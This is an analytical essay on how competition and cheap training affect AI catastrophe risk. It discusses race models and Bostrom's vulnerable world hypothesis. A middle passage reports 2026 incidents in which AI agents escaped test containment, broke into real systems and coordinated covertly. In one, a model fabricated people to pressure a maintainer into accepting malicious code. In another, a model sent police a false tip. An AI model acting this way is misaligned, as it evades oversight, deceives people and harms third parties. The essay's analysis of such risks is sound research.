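The calculations so far treat each developer's caution as fixed, but competition can reduce it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams trying to be the first to build a powerful AI:

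1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. The team with the highest c − s finishes first.
3. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

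A large μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they settle on the safety level

s = μ / (e × n)

or on complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The team suffers the extra danger only if it wins, though, and its chance of winning is 1/n. With more rivals, each team therefore has less to lose by being careless.

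Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know only their own capability and where they know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a race where μ is 6, meaning skill matters much more than cutting corners, and e is 0.5, meaning the teams are only moderately hostile.

| Teams | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If each knows only its own capability | If all know everyone's |
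|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |
| 10 | 0% | 4% | 33% |
| 100 | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Adding teams never reduces the risk when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, or when they know everyone's. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are careful. Going from two teams to five then makes the race safer, because a weak team is less likely to win. With a hundred teams, this advantage disappears.

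In this model, a leading team cuts safety when it sees that the next team is close behind, so knowing about rivals is dangerous. The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. If teams have little hostility toward each other and skill matters little, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

Later models differ on how information affects risk. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, include luck, so a weaker state can win. Two states that know each other's capabilities may find that one is far ahead, and then they compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

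Secrecy can also undermine restraint when rivals respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause whenever they like, and that both lose all future profits if a disaster happens. At low risk, the firms only race. At middling risk, they may either race or hold back together, and at high risk, continuous racing is no longer stable. Mutual restraint becomes harder if each firm can hide its progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. A person training an AI at home would be much harder to observe than a rival company.

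In most of these models, extra competitors add danger, but for different reasons. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more firms moves spending from safety to speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even when they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

Gan distinguishes two reasons why companies go too fast. Each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize, and each ignores the part of the danger that falls on its rivals. In his main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. These figures are illustrative, since he chose the 75% as a starting assumption. He also assumes that each lab's AI becomes less dangerous as more labs join, so that the total risk changes only because the labs change their pace. That doesn't fit small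 developers well, because adding more AIs doesn't make each one safer. When Gan instead keeps the danger of each lab's AI fixed, the labs sometimes slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates, up to five labs.

In Gan's model, if one lab slows almost to a stop while two rivals respond in their own interest, the risk falls only from 75% to 57%, whereas the same limit on all three would bring it down to 6%. Gan also finds that labs would choose to slow down if all of them published every discovery immediately, since none could get ahead. This gives some support to publishing a cheap algorithm, but developers could still keep their own improvements secret.

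Most small developers would be behind the leaders, and it isn't clear whether that would make them more careless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players tended to make unsafe choices after falling behind. This finding came from an exploratory analysis of a short game in which the risks fell only on the player who took them. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, models races between countries. In its model, a laggard that is much weaker than the leader, or only moderately hostile to it, waits until it catches up before using a risky technology.

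Race models fit companies competing for a large prize better than they fit hobbyists. Someone who trains a general AI to help with a small business isn't trying to finish first, but might still be careless from lack of time or knowledge. So racing would mostly raise p among the leading developers, and other causes of carelessness would matter more among the thousands behind them.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winning team can cause a disaster. If training were cheap, the losers would finish their AIs too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's. A race among many small developers could thus raise p for each of them and leave many of them running AIs that could go wrong.

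### What evidence bears on p?

Nobody has measured p for general AI, because no general AI exists. Most expert forecasts are for the whole world. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%, a forecast by the group Samotsvety of a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and a 75% estimate by the AI Futures Project for a takeoff at full speed.

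Turning a forecast like this into p requires knowing why the forecaster chose it. Someone who expects five leading developers and a 5% total risk might think that each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If cheap training led to 10,000 equally risky developers, a catastrophe would then be nearly certain. Another person might give the same 5% because they see a 5% chance that nobody can align a powerful AI. In that case, adding developers would barely change the total.

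The closest thing to direct evidence comes from 2026, when AI agents at well-funded companies repeatedly acted on real systems outside their tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them offline during an internal evaluation, and had broken into some of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* describes how the agents worked together over unauthorized channels. Anthropic then found three cases in which its models had gained access to real organizations during security tests. Some models exploited weaknesses in their isolation, while others had been told they were in a simulation but were connected to the internet because of a configuration error.

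AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a simulated network that summer when the model attacked a real software project on GitHub. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that it invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving malicious code. The attack failed. The model persisted after testers told it that it was dealing with real people, and it often acknowledged that it could do harm. A less capable Anthropic model, asked only to make up and carry out sample tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam.

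These companies had security staff, and in the GitHub case a government institute was running the test. A small developer would usually have neither, so containment would probably fail more often. Failures would also be harder to trace. On 28 September the research lab Transluce told the Canadian government that AI agents had tried to hack its national archive in May and June, but couldn't confidently say whose agents they were.

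The incidents still can't supply a figure for general AI:

- None of them was a catastrophe. They are evidence of how often containment fails, and p also depends on how often a failure becomes a disaster that nobody can stop.
- A list of incidents leaves out the tests in which nothing went wrong, and some failures may have gone unnoticed.
- Many of the models were taking part in hacking tests, which encourage break-ins, and at least some had their usual safeguards switched off.
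- Agents that work together fail together, so a large group of them is closer to one piece of evidence than to hundreds.
- All the models were language models. A brain-like AI might be more or less likely to behave this way.

Even for one kind of failure, the rate depends heavily on the model. After the GitHub incident, Anthropic replayed the test many times from a chosen point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Because every replay started from that point, the figures don't measure how often a model would reach it by itself.

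Direct testing couldn't establish a very low p either. If an event hasn't happened in N independent trials, we can be about 95% sure that its probability is below 3/N. A hundred general AIs that ran safely would show only that p was probably below 3%, which is far too high for 10,000 developers. Showing that p was below one in a million would take about three million safe trials. Airlines now have fatal accidents on fewer than one flight in a million, but they reached that rate by studying decades of crashes, and there were always people left to investigate them.

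## Is cheap general AI a case of Bostrom's "vulnerable world"?

Many independent developers could together pose so much risk that a cheap training algorithm would wreck civilization unless governments changed a great deal. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether some inventions are like that. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody seems to have drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and a ball can't be put back once it is drawn.

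Bostrom thinks we were lucky that nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. He imagines that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery. In this scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could persuade other physicists to keep quiet only by telling them why. A government could ban nuclear physics, but the physicists it shut out would work out the reason. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. Extortionists, people with grudges and people who were just curious would destroy many cities.

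A cheap training algorithm would resemble this imaginary bomb in many ways, because the idea would be short and millions of people already own the equipment. But almost everyone would support a ban on the bomb because it is useful only for destruction, whereas almost everyone would have some use for a general AI.

### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

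- Weak preventive policing. States can't watch people closely enough to stop every small group from doing something highly illegal, even if more than 99% of the population strongly opposes it.
- Weak global governance. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when they think their security is at stake.
- Widely varying motives. Many people and states want money, power or convenience, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

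Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population, or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Today 15% is about 1.2 billion people. Both world wars and the 1918 flu combined killed less than half that share of the population. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

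"Extremely likely" is a demanding standard. With 10,000 independent developers, cheap general AI would meet it if each had a 0.1% chance of devastating civilization, but not if each had a one-in-a-million chance.

### Which type would cheap general AI be?

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types. The last column of the table applies them to cheap general AI.

| Type | What goes wrong | His example | Closest case with cheap general AI |
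|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few who want it can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Someone uses a home-trained AI to make and release a deadly germ |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear war in which whoever strikes first survives | Leading developers launch AIs they don't trust, because a rival might launch first |
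| Type-2b | Very many people each do a little harm for their own benefit | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three | Thousands of developers skip safety steps to save time |
| Type-0 | Responsible people use a technology with a hidden danger | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter | Everyone uses a well-tested alignment method with a flaw nobody found |

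Deliberate misuse of cheap general AI fits Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability only if the people who would misuse it could together do enough harm to devastate civilization. Bostrom imagines a world where a team of five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably escape. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

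Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, regardless of the punishment. If a million typical people could get cheap training code to work, about one of them would be such a person, and that person would have to kill 1.2 billion people alone to reach his threshold. If finished AIs spread to a billion users, there would be about a thousand such people, and each would have to kill 1.2 million. How widely finished AIs spread could therefore matter more than how many people could train one. Even 1.2 million deaths is far more than any lone attacker has ever caused, and a trial with 2025 chatbots found that they did not clearly help beginners in a laboratory.

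A developer who destroys civilization by mistake fits Type-0 better. The closest real precedent is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it reached 15 because one form of lithium in the bomb contributed when they had assumed it wouldn't. In 1942, physicists had worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and had calculated that it wouldn't. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in the calculation about lithium and not the one about the atmosphere.

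Bostrom restricts Type-0 to bad luck, meaning that people would have gone ahead even if they had all been able to coordinate. A developer who tests an AI as thoroughly as anyone knows how, and still loses control of it, fits this definition. A hobbyist who deletes the tests because they keep stopping the training run is instead closer to Type-2b, because the hobbyist gets a faster result while everybody else shares the danger. Bostrom's example of Type-2b involves accumulating harm rather than accumulating risk, but he counts a risk of disaster as harm in Type-2a, and the same reasoning seems to apply here.

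The temptation to train a general AI would be strong. Bostrom guesses that a gain of less than 1% of annual income might persuade half the world's people to do something that would devastate civilization if that many people did it. A general AI could be worth far more than that to its owner. It would also be harder to regulate than pollution, because a government can fine polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who get away with it, but even one escaped AI might do intolerable harm.

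Racing among powerful actors fits Type-2a. Bostrom imagines that careful work during the Manhattan Project had shown a 1% chance of the first bomb igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb. He notes that a leading AI developer could face a similar choice between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Such a race can happen even if training is expensive, but cheap training would make it harder to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a coordinated pause becomes more difficult as more actors become able to develop advanced AI.

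### What the types leave out

In all four of Bostrom's types, people decide to use the technology, but general AI could also act by itself. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes building it as adding "a new species of intelligence to Earth". Bostrom's third feature is a recognizably human range of motives, but a badly trained AI might have goals that no person has. It could also copy itself, so counting the people who want everyone dead might greatly underestimate the number of dangerous actors.

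The AIs could also invent new technologies. Tens of thousands of general AIs doing research would draw from Bostrom's urn much faster than people do now, and some of what they drew might be dangerous even if the AIs were obedient.

On the other hand, general AI could help end the semi-anarchic condition by making policing much more effective, and it could strengthen other defenses. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable. Whether defenders could keep up depends on the kind of attack, and biological attacks look the hardest to stop.

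The same algorithm could therefore be a black ball or a gray one depending on when it appeared. Bergal used the phrase "vulnerable world" for the case where unsafe AGI spreads first. If aligned systems and good defenses came first, many of the same developers might do little harm.

### Which remedies would still work?

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, building extremely effective preventive policing, and building effective global governance. The first two would help less if the hardware needed to train general AI were already common.

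Bostrom rejects a halt to all invention because it is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He favors slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. For example, he advises researchers not to work on laser enrichment of uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce. With cheap general AI, this would mean delaying the algorithm while researchers worked on alignment and defense. The delay could help even if people already owned many graphics cards, as long as nobody had found the algorithm. Once it was published, a government could restrict sales of new cards, but people would already have enough old ones to train an AI.

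Changing people's motives would do little to prevent deliberate mass killing. Suppose 100 people would use a new weapon to kill as many as they could, and 1.2 billion deaths counts as devastation. Each of them would have to kill 12 million to reach that total. If a campaign dissuaded half of them, the remaining 50 would each have to kill 24 million. The campaign would therefore prevent devastation only if the weapon let one person kill between 12 and 24 million. If a new weapon's power could be anywhere from a million deaths to eight billion, with each factor of ten equally likely, the chance that it falls in that range is about 8%. Bostrom reaches a similar figure of 5% to 10%. If one person could kill everyone, the campaign would have to dissuade every person who wanted to.

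Bostrom thinks Type-1 vulnerabilities in general require preventive policing. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the recordings and alerts human officers, who can send the police. He estimates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global output.

Such a system might well catch someone growing a deadly germ, but catching someone training an AI would be harder. Bostrom says that success depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from activities that should remain legal. Training on ten gaming cards might take two weeks, and from the outside it would look like rendering a film or ordinary research. The cards would draw about 4.5 kilowatts, less than many home chargers for electric cars. Bostrom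 adds that the police wouldn't need to break encryption, because the cameras would record whatever people typed and read. But an AI acting on its own wouldn't need a keyboard or a screen, so the police would have to monitor computers as well as people.

Global governance could still restrain a race between states or large companies, which are few and fairly easy to find. It couldn't restrain hobbyists unless each government could also police its own population, and that policing would fail if one country refused to take part. The world would therefore need both global governance and domestic policing to deal with cheap general AI. Bostrom thinks the two together would stabilize most vulnerabilities, though he doesn't claim they would be desirable overall.

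He also doubts that governments could safely wait until the danger was obvious. Both superpowers knew for decades that nuclear war might destroy them, but achieved only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take many years to build, while somebody could post a dangerous discovery online tomorrow. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, which he admits would make it easier for a later government to turn it against its people.

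### Objections

History so far gives the hypothesis little support. The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had seen no data series showing small groups doing more and more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons using an index of how many people they can kill. The AK-47 and nuclear weapons came out about equal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

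This is good evidence against a steady trend, but a single exceptional invention would be enough to make the hypothesis true. Until 1933 no data series would have predicted nuclear weapons. As one reader pointed out under Hanson's post, cost per death is also a poor guide when the weapon is stolen, since thieves don't pay to build it. This applies even more to software, which people can copy for almost nothing.

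*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we needn't assume technological development will continue. The first point would be reassuring if a catastrophe took hundreds of attackers, but much less so if it took one. The second is compatible with the hypothesis, which is only about what happens if development continues, but it suggests that restricting development deserves more attention than Bostrom gives it.

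A more serious objection is that the remedy might be worse than the danger. Bostrom warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a bad world government might never allow experiments that would reveal a better way. Tabarrok, who argued that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, thinks this kind of surveillance would do harm even if only preventing extinction mattered. In the discussion under his essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he argues that a government with such power wouldn't need to stop pandemics to stay rich, and might even create them to keep its position. He notes that nearly every country pays for wasteful farm subsidies because a small group benefits, so a government may know the right policy and still not choose it.

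Tabarrok would rather rely on vaccines, masks and other protective inventions. A commenter answers that a Type-1 vulnerability is by definition one where these fail. He replies that surveillance is then necessary only by definition. Both are right, and the remaining disagreement is about whether protection would arrive in time.

When the danger is general AI, the surveillance system could itself cause the disaster it is meant to prevent if it were misaligned. Tabarrok describes it as an AI with access to most of what people see and hear, and the power to send armed men after anyone it classifies as dangerous. Software that only flags suspicious recordings for human officers would be safer, but it might not detect a dangerous training run.

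Hanson adds that extreme cases make bad law, since it may be very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that more government would prevent against an unlikely one that it would cause. This argument is weaker for cheap general AI if the risk per developer is substantial, because the disaster would no longer be unlikely.

### Fragility without a black ball

The world could also collapse without any single disastrous invention. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim argues that white and gray balls can become dangerous as they accumulate. He compares civilization to a robot exploring unknown ground, which might fall into a trap or might dig so much that the ground gives way.

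In Manheim's simplest model, a system that needs all its parts is more likely to fail the more parts it has, just as the total risk rises with the number of independent developers. Failures can also have a shared cause. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory. Manheim thinks companies invest too little in resilience because a company can lose no more than its own value, while a wider collapse harms everyone.

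He argues that better policing and fewer people with destructive motives wouldn't prevent a collapse, because one can happen without anyone wanting it. He recommends investing in technologies that make systems more resilient, and thinks global governance and some restrictions on technology would also help.

If hospitals, power companies and farms came to depend on AIs trained with the same published code, one flaw could stop many of them at once. An attacker would also need to do less damage to bring down a fragile world. But Manheim's argument assumes that weaknesses stay hard to find and that resources never become abundant enough to make resilience easy, and general AI might change both. He presents fragility as an additional way for the world to be vulnerable, so his argument gives no reason to worry less about a single invention.

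### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

The vulnerable world hypothesis sets no date, so no number of safe years would refute it, and the clearest evidence for it would be the devastation it describes. Manheim argues that even proof that no single technology destroys civilization by default wouldn't refute it, because an accumulation of technologies still might. The hypothesis is therefore more useful for classifying dangers than for predicting them.

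Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a map of possible technologies, or "tech tree", that would show in advance where the dangerous ones are. Such a map would have been hard to draw for nuclear weapons. In a 1933 speech, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard, annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech, went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction. A map might be easier to draw for cheap general AI, because researchers already suspect that it is possible and can measure how much compute each new learning method needs.
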